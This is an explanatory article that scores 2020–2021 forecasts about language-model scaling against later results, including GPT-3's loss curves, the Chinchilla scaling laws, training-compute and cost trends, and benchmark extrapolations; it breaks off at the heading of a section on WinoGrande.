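# How the Strong Scaling Hypothesis Predictions of 2020 and 2021 Turned Out

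## What was predicted, by whom, and how to score it

In May 2020 the American AI company OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that predicts how a text will continue. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2. The two had almost the same design, yet GPT-3 could take on a new task after reading a few examples. Some observers concluded that much larger networks of the same kind would become broadly intelligent. Others saw an expensive demonstration of an old method's limits. People on both sides wrote down their predictions, and by the end of 2025 a good part of them could be checked.

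### How GPT-3 learned

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. A formula that estimates a house's price as a fixed sum plus an amount per square metre has two. GPT-3 has 175 billion, which it uses to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text. After "The cat climbed the", a good model gives "tree" a high probability and "treaty" almost none.

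The parameters start out random. In pretraining, a computer runs the network over a very large collection of text, compares each prediction with the token that comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports training it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with books and English Wikipedia added. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is one bit; at one eighth, it is three bits. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens come to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

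Until then, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labeled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues. For instance, the most likely continuation of "dog: chien, house: maison, bread:" is "pain". The model's parameters don't change. Few-shot tests include as many examples as fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. One-shot tests include one example, and zero-shot tests include only an instruction.

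On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot, ahead of models that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer from memory. It did poorly on some other tests, such as ANLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens to measure the effect of size. Loss kept falling along the curve fitted to smaller models, and scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened with size too, so the larger models gained more from the examples.

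### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gave the best-known optimistic reading in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Branwen defined the strong scaling hypothesis roughly as the claim that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally", because such behavior is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data.

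Branwen supports the hypothesis with an argument about loss, the number of bits a model needs to predict each character. His stage-by-stage numbers, which he calls illustrative, start at 8 bits for a model that guesses at random. Learning which letters are common lowers the loss to about 5 bits, learning spelling to 3 or 4, and learning associations between words to under 3. After that, the gains shrink while the things learned get harder. A model that always uses "she" for Janelle beats one that picks at random between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any human reader would notice the wrong pronoun. People need about 0.7 bits per character. Branwen thinks the last part of the gap between models and people consists of causality, common sense and the reading of other people's motives, and that a model that closed it could replace people in any kind of writing job.

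Branwen did not find this argument convincing on its own and compared it to a magic trick. Learning the last bits might require more text than exists, or the model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Branwen found the evidence that the curves had held more convincing, having suspected that they were already bending and that further scaling might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. But GPT-3 went well past that size with no visible bend.

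The weak scaling hypothesis, which Branwen attributes to the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, holds that size matters but is not enough. Researchers must find the right algorithms, replicating a mammalian brain module by module, before each module can benefit from more compute. Branwen held a rival view and wrote this description to explain why DeepMind had not built GPT-3 itself, so it deserves some caution.

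Both versions allow for very capable large models by 2025. They differ on what would happen if nobody invented anything new before then, so a high test score in 2025 does not by itself show which version is right.

Other writers define the weak and strong versions differently. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) define the weak version as only the claim that loss falls predictably as compute grows. Their strong version adds that new abilities appear unexpectedly along the way. They argue that the weak version is falsifiable but the strong version is not, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. That seems right about the general thesis, but a proponent's prediction that a model of a particular size will pass a particular test can still be falsified.

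### Proponents, skeptics and a middle position

Branwen named Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, as the people at OpenAI who believed the hypothesis and bet the company's money on it. Another proponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a year-by-year scenario in 2021 of the years ahead. The skeptics included Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, and Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that expanding hardware and data was the wrong path. Some forecasters took neither side and only made numerical predictions of future test scores.

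The blogger nostalgebraist fits neither camp for a different reason. In a draft written in July 2021 and published unfinished that November, nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, complained that nearly everyone was either too impressed by scaling or not impressed enough. The post lays out the enthusiasts' case in four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data, with no new ideas needed, so someone will do it.
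2. It could well keep falling until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large fraction of all human abilities.
4. Each feasible increase in scale makes models noticeably smarter.

nostalgebraist accepted the first three and doubted the fourth. If a noticeable gain in intelligence takes one order of magnitude of extra scale, the forecasts matter. If it takes a hundred, they do not. The enthusiasts' evidence for the fast version was that GPT-3 was plainly smarter than GPT-2, and nostalgebraist thought that evidence poor. A few-shot score mixes two things, whether the model can do the task and whether it can guess which task the prompt is asking for, and larger models improve at both. On most of the paper's tasks GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. Another blogger, janus, had found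 that GPT-3's zero-shot failures at translating French were often cases where it never attempted a translation. The examples in the prompt apparently told a competent translator what the job was.

This is a strong objection to reading few-shot scores as a measure of intelligence. It is weaker as a forecast, because a poor measure can hide a large gain as easily as a small one. As nostalgebraist conceded, GPT-3 might be far smarter than its results could show. The post does make predictions, though. Future models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate the routine language work that one could almost imagine giving to GPT-3, but their abstract reasoning would stay weak relative to their other abilities, and little would come of it. GPT-4 would still contradict itself, though less often than GPT-3, which had killed Dumbledore in a Harry Potter plot summary and then put him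 in the hospital wing.

By November, nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed all of this. The draft had called sudden jumps in scores very hard to find, but nostalgebraist conceded in an added note that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of hard tasks, showed such jumps on two tasks at around 100 billion parameters.

### The scoring rules

Branwen challenged anyone still certain that general intelligence was decades away: "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?" The demand was fair, but proponents also had trouble meeting it. Branwen's own answer to the question of what larger models would learn was "I don't know." A note from December 2020 adds that almost no researcher had publicly predicted what models with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters could do.

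A claim gets a verdict only if it has a threshold, meaning a result that an outsider could recognize, and either a date or a scale. "Models will keep getting better" fails both requirements, and so does "Scaling will never produce understanding" unless its author names a test of understanding. The scoring date is December 31, 2025, and results from 2026 count only as later evidence.

| Verdict | When a claim earns it |
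|---|---|
| Met | The result reached the threshold by the scoring date, or at the stated scale; "early" or "late" records how it compares with a stated date |
| Partly met | Some parts of a compound claim came true, or the result fell narrowly short |
| Missed | The scoring date passed, or models reached the stated scale, without the result |
| Not scorable | The claim has no threshold, or neither a date nor a scale |

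"Met, late" is a generous verdict when the point of a forecast was speed, and it should not pass for a success.

Claims that depend on model size need to be scored separately from claims with dates. Branwen wrote, from eyeballing the graphs, that many benchmarks like WinoGrande, a test of commonsense pronoun resolution, "would fall by 10t parameters" (ten trillion). Because this claim specifies a size rather than a date, it isn't false at the end of 2025 if nobody has trained a model that large. A smaller model that passes the test satisfies it, since "by" sets an upper limit. The word "fall" is ambiguous, as it could mean matching people or only beating the previous record.

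The same rules exclude much of nostalgebraist's list. "Banal" and "little will come of it" can't be scored because neither has a threshold. The Dumbledore forecast names a model, but a single slip would confirm it, so its coming true would be hardly any evidence about scaling.

### Three hazards in the record

Scoring should cover everything an author committed to, including asides, because people repeat the predictions that came true. Kokotajlo's scenario received a detailed grading in 2025, but nobody grades forgotten forecasts, and a collection of famous successes would favor whichever side had better publicity. The same bias can arise within a single essay. Branwen asked in 2020 whether GPT-3 would set off an arms race toward systems a hundred times larger, trained on video and robotics data as well as text, and a bracketed note dated October 19, 2025 now reads "Roughly, yes." But Branwen's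 actual forecast, in the essay's introduction, was that many organizations were unlikely to change their research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'".

That bracketed note also illustrates the second hazard, that web essays change. A bibliographic entry dates *The scaling hypothesis* to May 28, 2020. The text began as a section of Branwen's newsletter *May 2020 News* (2020) and later moved to its own page, which has kept growing. One passage counts the days up to October 26, 2020, and an appendix discusses a robotics system from 2022. The newsletter still refers readers to footnote 18 for a comparison with human performance that is now in footnote 20.

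Any claim that depends on exact wording should be checked against an archived copy from 2020 or 2021. Quotations by others also help. In 2021, nostalgebraist quoted several of Branwen's sentences, including the magic-trick passage but not the WinoGrande sentence, and the quotations match the current page. Branwen's follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), speculates about 2023 and 2024, and does not count toward the 2020 record because it was written with two more years of evidence.

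The third hazard, which is harder to guard against, is that a prediction can come true for a reason its author did not give. If someone said in 2020 that a larger network would pass some exam by 2025, the prediction is scored "met" if a model passed it by then. But the result may not support the strong scaling hypothesis if the model also relied on years of new post-training methods, or used far more computation per answer than GPT-3 did. The verdict therefore records only whether the predicted result occurred. Determining whether scale caused it requires different evidence, chiefly controlled comparisons.

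### One claim put through the rules

LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage when the final sentence alone is not enough to guess it. Bisk and colleagues noted that one recent record-holder was twice the size of another but scored only 1.5 points higher. They wrote that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quote this and reply with GPT-3's results.

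As a statement about the whole field, the claim can't be scored because it has no threshold or date. Brown and colleagues' answer, that the path was "still promising", can't be scored either. But they read the claim more narrowly, as a claim that returns on LAMBADA were diminishing, and that version can be scored. GPT-3 was about ten times the size of the previous record-holder, the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, a difference of a little over three doublings. At 1.5 points per doubling, the record should have risen from 68% to about 73%, or less if returns were diminishing. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot, so the narrower claim was wrong.

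The few-shot result was 86.4%, an improvement of 18 points, and much of that gain came from the prompt rather than the model's size. A model that merely continues text has no indication that the answer must be exactly one final word, and fill-in-the-blank examples make that clear. The same format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by about 10, so a model had to be fairly large to benefit. But with those examples, a GPT-3 variant with only 2.7 billion parameters also beat Turing-NLG, a model more than six times its size.

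## Predictions about training loss, model size and spending

In 2020, researchers had formulas only for loss, so that year's most precise forecasts were about loss rather than test scores. Forecasts of model size relied on the same formulas, as did many extrapolations of benchmark scores.

### The curves

In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported how loss changes as a language model grows. They trained networks of the GPT type with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When nothing else held a model back, its loss L followed a power law in each of three quantities:

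- parameters N: L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
- training tokens D: L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
- training compute C, if spent in the best way: L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here C is in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because the exponents are small, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by only about 11%. Changing the network's proportions, for instance by making it deeper and narrower, hardly affected the loss.

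Brown and colleagues extended the compute curve by two orders of magnitude with GPT-3 and smaller versions of it. They fitted L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, where L is the loss and C is compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the formula gives a loss of 1.73. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.895. With a thousand times GPT-3's compute, the loss would be 1.24, the figure Branwen gave in *The Scaling Hypothesis* for "a hypothetical GPT-4" of that scale.

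Branwen also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but those figures are in different units. The 3.3 is in bits, because it is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity, which was about 10. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among.) The 1.73 is in nats, which use the natural logarithm. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss in nats, and the GPT-3 fit continues their curve. At 3,640 petaflop/s-days, their older formula gives 1.76 nats, close to 1.73. In nats, GPT-2's loss was 2.30, so GPT-3 cut it by about a quarter.

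The slip weakened Branwen's case. Branwen asked what another 30% reduction would bring if a 50% reduction had brought so much. In the correct units, a 25% reduction had brought GPT-3's new abilities, and a thousand times more compute was projected to bring another 28%.

### Extrapolating to human level

A footnote in the essay extends the curve to human performance. Few measurements of people existed, so Branwen guessed. On LAMBADA, GPT-3's perplexity was 3.0 zero-shot and 1.92 few-shot. OpenAI had given a range of 1 to 2 for people, without a source. Branwen concluded that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a human, so he put human loss at 0.86. Solving 2.57 × (3,640 × x)^−0.048 = 0.86 gives x ≈ 2.2 million, which means human-level text prediction would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute.

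The compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, Branwen estimated, the 22 doublings needed for such a model would take a little over six years, until 2027. Branwen also made an estimate based on cost. The model would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020, and if the cost of a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, it would fall to about $1 billion in 2038. Branwen called the extrapolation irresponsible and thought the 2027 date was a good reason to expect the compute trend to break.

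The 2.2 million figure is much less certain than it looks. Because the curve is so flat, raising the human loss by 10% cuts the required compute about sevenfold. The calculation also confuses loss with perplexity. The evidence that GPT-3 was twice as bad as people consists of perplexities, but Branwen halved the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Halving GPT-3's perplexity instead gives a human loss of 1.04 nats and reduces the required compute to about 42,000 times GPT-3's.

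### The contradiction near a trillion parameters

Kaplan and colleagues had already found that their formulas could not all be true beyond a certain point. This conflict follows from their advice on how to use more compute. They found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the number of tokens only as about C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model over five times larger and train it on less than twice the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this looks odd at first, since the exponent for data in the loss formulas is larger than the one for parameters. The advice rests on the finding that large models learn more from each token, which makes it efficient to stop training them early.

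But the data formula also limits how low the loss can go with a given amount of text. If the text grows so slowly, that limit falls only as about C^−0.03, while the compute formula has the loss falling as C^−0.05, so the predicted loss must eventually drop below the limit. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, and warned that these values could be off by a factor of ten either way. Their laws had to fail at or before that point. The researchers conjectured that it might also be the point where models of this type had extracted all the reliable information in text.

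GPT-3 was already close to the crossing. The compute at the crossing, 10,000 petaflop/s-days, is less than three times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and GPT-3's fitted loss of 1.73 was almost down to the crossing's 1.7. Branwen knew about the crossing, and his forecast of a 1.24 loss relied on a large assumption, that the curve would hold for another three orders of magnitude of compute before reaching it.

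The next very large model, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, did fall off the line. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, reports a nearly straight line from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, with Gopher noticeably away from it. The fit held for a collection of books but failed badly for a set of article summaries. The DeepMind researchers wrote that either Gopher had too little training or the power law was bending.

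### Chinchilla

Evidence soon favored the view that large models had been trained on too little data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained over 400 models to find the best way to divide compute between model size and data. One of their three methods fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. Within a budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too little capacity and larger ones were trained on too little text. The best size grew as C^0.49, where C is compute. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46, against 0.73 from Kaplan and colleagues. These results imply that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate, each roughly tripling when compute increases tenfold.

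The two groups disagreed largely because of how they set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to a model during training. Developers lower it over the course of a run, and the result is best when the decline ends as the training data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so their measurements from partway through a run made short training look worse than it is. This distorted their estimate of the value of more data. Many of their models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

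Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. Two large runs are limited evidence for a general law, as the DeepMind team acknowledged, but the result was hard to explain if model size mattered most.

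When data grows as fast as the model, the contradiction no longer arises in the form Kaplan and colleagues gave it. The new formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, still has a floor, E, which is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters (N) and data (D) because text is partly unpredictable. DeepMind's fit put E at about 1.69 nats. DeepMind used different text and tokens from OpenAI, so this figure does not directly limit GPT-3's curve. However, the GPT-3 formula has no floor, and the forecasts of 1.24 and 0.86 depend on the true floor being far below GPT-3's loss. The forecast of 1.24 cannot be scored because the developers of the largest models have not published a loss on GPT-3's validation text.

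### Parameters and compute since GPT-3

Chinchilla separated forecasts of training compute from forecasts of model size, which had looked like a single forecast in 2020. The formulas of that year implied that a thousand times more compute meant a vastly larger model. The research group Epoch AI estimates training compute from published details or hardware, or from test scores when neither is available. Its estimates based on test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

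| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 160 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 120 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 200 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1,500 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 |

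Branwen expected models to use 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. xAI's Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, passed the top of that range. The forecast was met, but it deserves less credit than a dated forecast because it gave no date. Part of Grok 4's compute went into post-training, which Branwen's curve does not cover.

The forecast of model size did less well and was only partly met. Branwen wrote that it would be "both possible and useful to head to trillions of parameters", for perhaps $10 million to $100 million. If every parameter counts, Google passed one trillion in 2021 with Switch Transformer and GLaM, which Hoffmann and colleagues list at 1.7 trillion and 1.2 trillion. But these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network for each token. Branwen was thinking of dense models like GPT-3, which use every parameter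 for every token. The largest dense model Hoffmann and colleagues list has 530 billion parameters. OpenAI never published GPT-4's size, and *Large Language Models* (2023) lists it as "1.4T (?)".

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used its additional compute mainly for more training data, not more parameters. It has 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on about 52 times as much text. That figure comes from Epoch's estimate of its training compute, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens at six operations per parameter per token. This is about 39 tokens per parameter, roughly double Chinchilla's ratio. The higher ratio makes training slightly less efficient but yields a smaller model, which costs less to run.

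For a model trained with Grok 4's compute, the older rule of Kaplan and colleagues, scaled up from GPT-3, would have called for about 38 trillion parameters, while Chinchilla's rule gives about 2 trillion. Branwen expected many benchmarks to be beaten at 10 trillion parameters. By Chinchilla's rule, a dense model of that size would need 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 26 times the compute of the largest run through 2025.

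Branwen's 2027 date for human-level prediction is after the scoring date, so it has no verdict yet, but compute has grown too slowly to meet it. Doubling every 3.4 months for five years would have produced a run about 200,000 times the size of GPT-3's, but the actual figure was 1,600 times. Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run 2.2 million times the size of GPT-3's would come around 2030.

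Chips were one reason for the slower pace. An analyst interviewed for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* said that making models 100 times larger every two years would require a company to expand its computing capacity tenfold each year, and called that unrealistic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, which was growing extremely fast, roughly quadrupled its capacity in 2024 and again in 2025. OpenAI also needed much of that capacity to serve its users.

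### Rivals and budgets

Branwen had much less confidence in people than in neural networks. Branwen described Google's laboratories as well equipped but lacking conviction, which fits the essay's forecast that an arms race was unlikely. At the end of October 2020 that forecast looked right, since nobody else had trained a dense model larger than 17 billion parameters. The term "arms race" has no set threshold, but Branwen gave a usable one, writing that "a critical indicator" would be whether organizations beyond "the usual suspects", which included Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and Facebook, joined in.

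The forecast is missed because they did join in, and Branwen, a leading proponent of scaling, was too cautious. By March 2022 three other developers had trained dense models larger than GPT-3. By mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, over 30 times GPT-3's compute. Twelve organizations had made them, and eight of these were neither OpenAI nor on Branwen's list, including Anthropic, xAI, the French company Mistral and China's ByteDance and Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta, which Branwen had thought uncommitted, together owned around a third of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

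Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher, made the opposite prediction in July 2020 in a post titled *Are we in an AI overhang?* An overhang here means that people could already build a far more powerful system than any that exists, and only need a reason to pay for it. Jones thought GPT-3 would be that reason. The post predicts projects 100 times larger within months at companies such as Google and Facebook, and argues that those companies could easily afford $1 billion or more for one.

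Jones was right about the companies and the scale. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra was probably the first model trained with more than 100 times GPT-3's compute. Llama 3.1, from Meta (formerly Facebook), passed that threshold seven months later, and the estimate of its compute is firmer. But the prediction came true late, as Gemini Ultra was released 41 months after the post, and the delay matters because Jones's point was that the jump would be sudden. The money was available in 2020, as Jones said, but chips, data centers and the decision to commit them took longer.

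In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. It uses similar numbers to estimate when someone will be able to afford enough compute to train a transformative AI (TAI) system. Three of its inputs can be compared with what happened later.

| Input | Cotra's central assumption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
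| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | About $490 million, for Grok 4 |
| Computing power per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | Doubled every 1.7 years from 2023 |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of ability | Halves every 2 to 3 years | Halved about every 8 months |

Epoch AI calculated the Grok 4 figure from an estimated 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips at about $2 an hour. The estimate rests partly on vague public statements by xAI, and it leaves out salaries and failed experiments. Grok 4 cost half the predicted amount, so the spending forecast is partly met. Cotra's hardware forecast is missed, because prices fell faster than predicted. The hardware figure comes from a November 2026 update by Epoch AI, so it includes some months after the scoring date, but a rough check over the whole period also shows a faster fall. GPT-3 cost around $5 million, so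 Grok 4 cost about 100 times as much for 1,600 times the compute. That is a sixteenfold improvement in compute per dollar, where Cotra's rate would have given fourfold.

Cotra's largest error was in algorithms. The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who compared models released between 2012 and 2023. Over five years, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of four if it halves every two and a half years, and by a factor of about 180 if it halves every eight months. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, also gives algorithmic progress as the main reason the report's dates now look too late. This error does not count in favor of the strong scaling hypothesis, because Cotra underestimated how much researchers would gain by improving their methods, which is the kind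 of progress the weak hypothesis calls for.

### The skeptics' bill

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues published the most detailed skeptical forecast about cost, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, in July 2020. They collected results from 1,058 papers and measured how error rates on well-known tests had fallen as compute rose. They concluded that progress along current lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable".

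Their main example was ImageNet, a test of recognizing objects in photographs, on which the best error rate was then 11.5%. Compute, measured by the hardware used in training, had risen with roughly the 14th power of performance. Cutting the error to 5%, a factor of 2.3, would therefore take over 100,000 times as much compute. Their table lists 10²⁸ FLOP and $100 billion for that improvement, and 10²⁰ dollars for an error of 1%. They also fitted an exponential curve, which matched the data about equally well and implied a cost of 10¹⁹ dollars for a 5% error.

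Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay these sums, and nobody did. They offered them as a measure of how much more efficient the methods would have to become. The $100 billion is about 200 times the estimated cost of Grok 4, and the 10²⁸ FLOP is about 20 times its compute. The best published ImageNet models still had an error of around 9% at the end of 2025, so the 5% target was not reached at a lower cost either. But ImageNet error had become a poor measure of progress, because many of the dataset's labels are wrong. Branwen pointed out that a 2020 Google model already matched a corrected set of labels better than the original labels did. The estimated cost of reaching a 5% error also assumed that methods would not improve, and they did, so the estimate cannot be scored.

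The broader warning was that computational limits would "soon be constraining". If "soon" means within five years, this was wrong, because the largest training run grew 1,600-fold and developers found the money to continue. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a single data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, at $35 billion.

In 2020, Branwen objected that the forecast inferred a scaling law from scattered numbers in unrelated papers instead of controlled experiments. That objection has held up. Compute explained 43% of the variation in the main ImageNet regression, whereas Kaplan and colleagues, who varied one thing at a time, got points that lay almost on a line. A more damaging problem is that the cost table leaves out algorithmic progress, which Thompson and colleagues measured in their own ImageNet analysis. When they added a time trend, three years of better algorithms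 were worth a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result halves every 11 months, which is much closer to the later estimate for language models than Cotra's assumption was. Thompson and colleagues doubted that this trend applied to the most advanced systems.

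## Predictions of benchmark scores

A forecast of loss doesn't show when a model will match people at answering science questions or solving mathematics problems. To predict that, some forecasters extended GPT-3's test scores along fitted curves, and others, a few of them paid, relied on judgment. The fitted curves were fairly accurate, but the forecasts based on judgment were mostly too low.

### Two extrapolations of GPT-3's scores

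Brown and colleagues published scores for eight model sizes on dozens of tests, which allowed others to extrapolate to larger models. *Predictions for GPT-N*, a forum post from July 2020, sorts the tests by the shape of their curves, mostly by eye. Ten seemed to be leveling off as models grew, including HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a description of an everyday event), LAMBADA and the reading exam RACE. Eight others rose in a straight line, including TriviaQA and AI2 ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. Arithmetic scores were curving upward, and the trend for WinoGrande was unclear. The post concludes that about half the tested skills "will likely not scale much with larger models."

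One reader pointed out that this method is flawed because accuracy can't exceed 100%, so every curve must eventually flatten. GPT-3 was already close to human or perfect scores on some of the ten tests. Another reader predicted that a large company other than OpenAI would release a text model with one to five trillion parameters and sell access to it before the end of 2020, but no company did.

Lukas Finnveden made a more careful attempt in December 2020 with *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. The method has four steps:

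1. Put every test on a common scale, where 0 is the score from guessing and 1 is the best achievable score, and average the tests within each of 11 categories.
2. Plot each category's few-shot score against the loss of the eight models, with loss on a logarithmic axis.
3. Fit a straight line and an S-curve to the eight points.
4. Use the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues to find the cheapest combination of parameters and training tokens that reaches a given loss, and from that the compute.

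Finnveden plotted scores against loss because Brown and colleagues had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens. By the scaling laws of the time, that was far more text than the small models needed, which made them unusually good for their size. A plot against size would have understated how much scores improve as models grow. The method assumes that two models with the same loss will get about the same scores, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on little.

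Scores in most categories rose at similar rates along fairly straight lines. The exceptions were arithmetic and unscrambling words, where scores stayed near zero and then rose sharply, and ANLI, where even GPT-3's scores had barely started to improve. Finnveden expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90%, where progress usually slows. The S-curves seemed a better central guess, though probably a little pessimistic, because progress on an S-curve starts slowing at the halfway point and the data showed no sign of that yet.

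On these curves, near-optimal scores required at least 1,000 times as much compute, which would cost around $1 billion in 2020 prices. Finnveden would have been somewhat surprised if a model with 100 times the compute reached them, but thought a further factor of 100 might be enough. Finnveden thought naive scaling alone would more likely than not reach them by 100,000 to 1 million times the compute, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better software and cheaper hardware might reduce that cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years.

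Finnveden also noted that models have beaten many tests by picking up statistical quirks in the questions, even though people often solve such questions by reasoning and assume a machine must do the same. High scores from a single model on nearly all of the tests, after at most 100 examples of each, would be harder to explain this way. Finnveden thought such a model could easily be adapted to customer service, routine assistant work and simple research help, but probably could not automate most of the economy.

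### How the curves held up

The first check came in April 2022 with Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden added its scores to the old graph without changing the curves. The average was on the S-curve trend. PaLM scored above the curve for SuperGLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and below the curves for general-knowledge questions and pronoun puzzles. Finnveden didn't give the average much weight because the choice of categories is arbitrary. Researchers had also had two years to improve their methods, so a result merely on trend could count as slightly disappointing.

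In May 2023 Finnveden added two more models, this time placing them with the Chinchilla formulas. PaLM-2, whose size was known only from a press leak, repeated PaLM's pattern. OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 tests, and its average on those four was again on trend. The scores in the table come from Brown and colleagues and from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). DROP is a reading test that often requires arithmetic.

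| Test | Judgment in July 2020 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 against Finnveden's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Leveling off | 79.3% | 95.3% | On it |
| AI2 ARC, harder set | Straight line | 51.5% | 96.3% | Above |
| WinoGrande | Unclear | 77.7% | 87.5% | Below |
| DROP | Unclear | 36.5% | 80.9% | Below |

Raw WinoGrande scores overstate performance because each question has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%. On a scale where guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, GPT-4 scored 75%. Its average over the four tests on that scale was about 86%, up from 50% for GPT-3.

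GPT-4's results agree with Finnveden's lower bound. It used 67 times GPT-3's compute, a little under two orders of magnitude, and was near the ceiling on two tests but not on the other two. The upper estimate can't be judged yet, because five orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3 is about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 60 times the largest training run through 2025. xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 used over three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, but xAI hasn't published their few-shot scores on these tests.

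The July 2020 post's predictions were less accurate. It listed HellaSwag first among the tests that would gain little, but GPT-4 cut the error rate there from about 21% to 5%, roughly human level. The post was also wrong about RACE, where GPT-3 got 46.8% of the high-school questions right and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus got about 93% in 2024. The post was more accurate about LAMBADA, where PaLM, with three times GPT-3's parameters, gained only about three points. Its claim that half of all the skills would not scale "much" can't be scored because it gives no threshold.

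### WinoGrande and the ten trillion parameters

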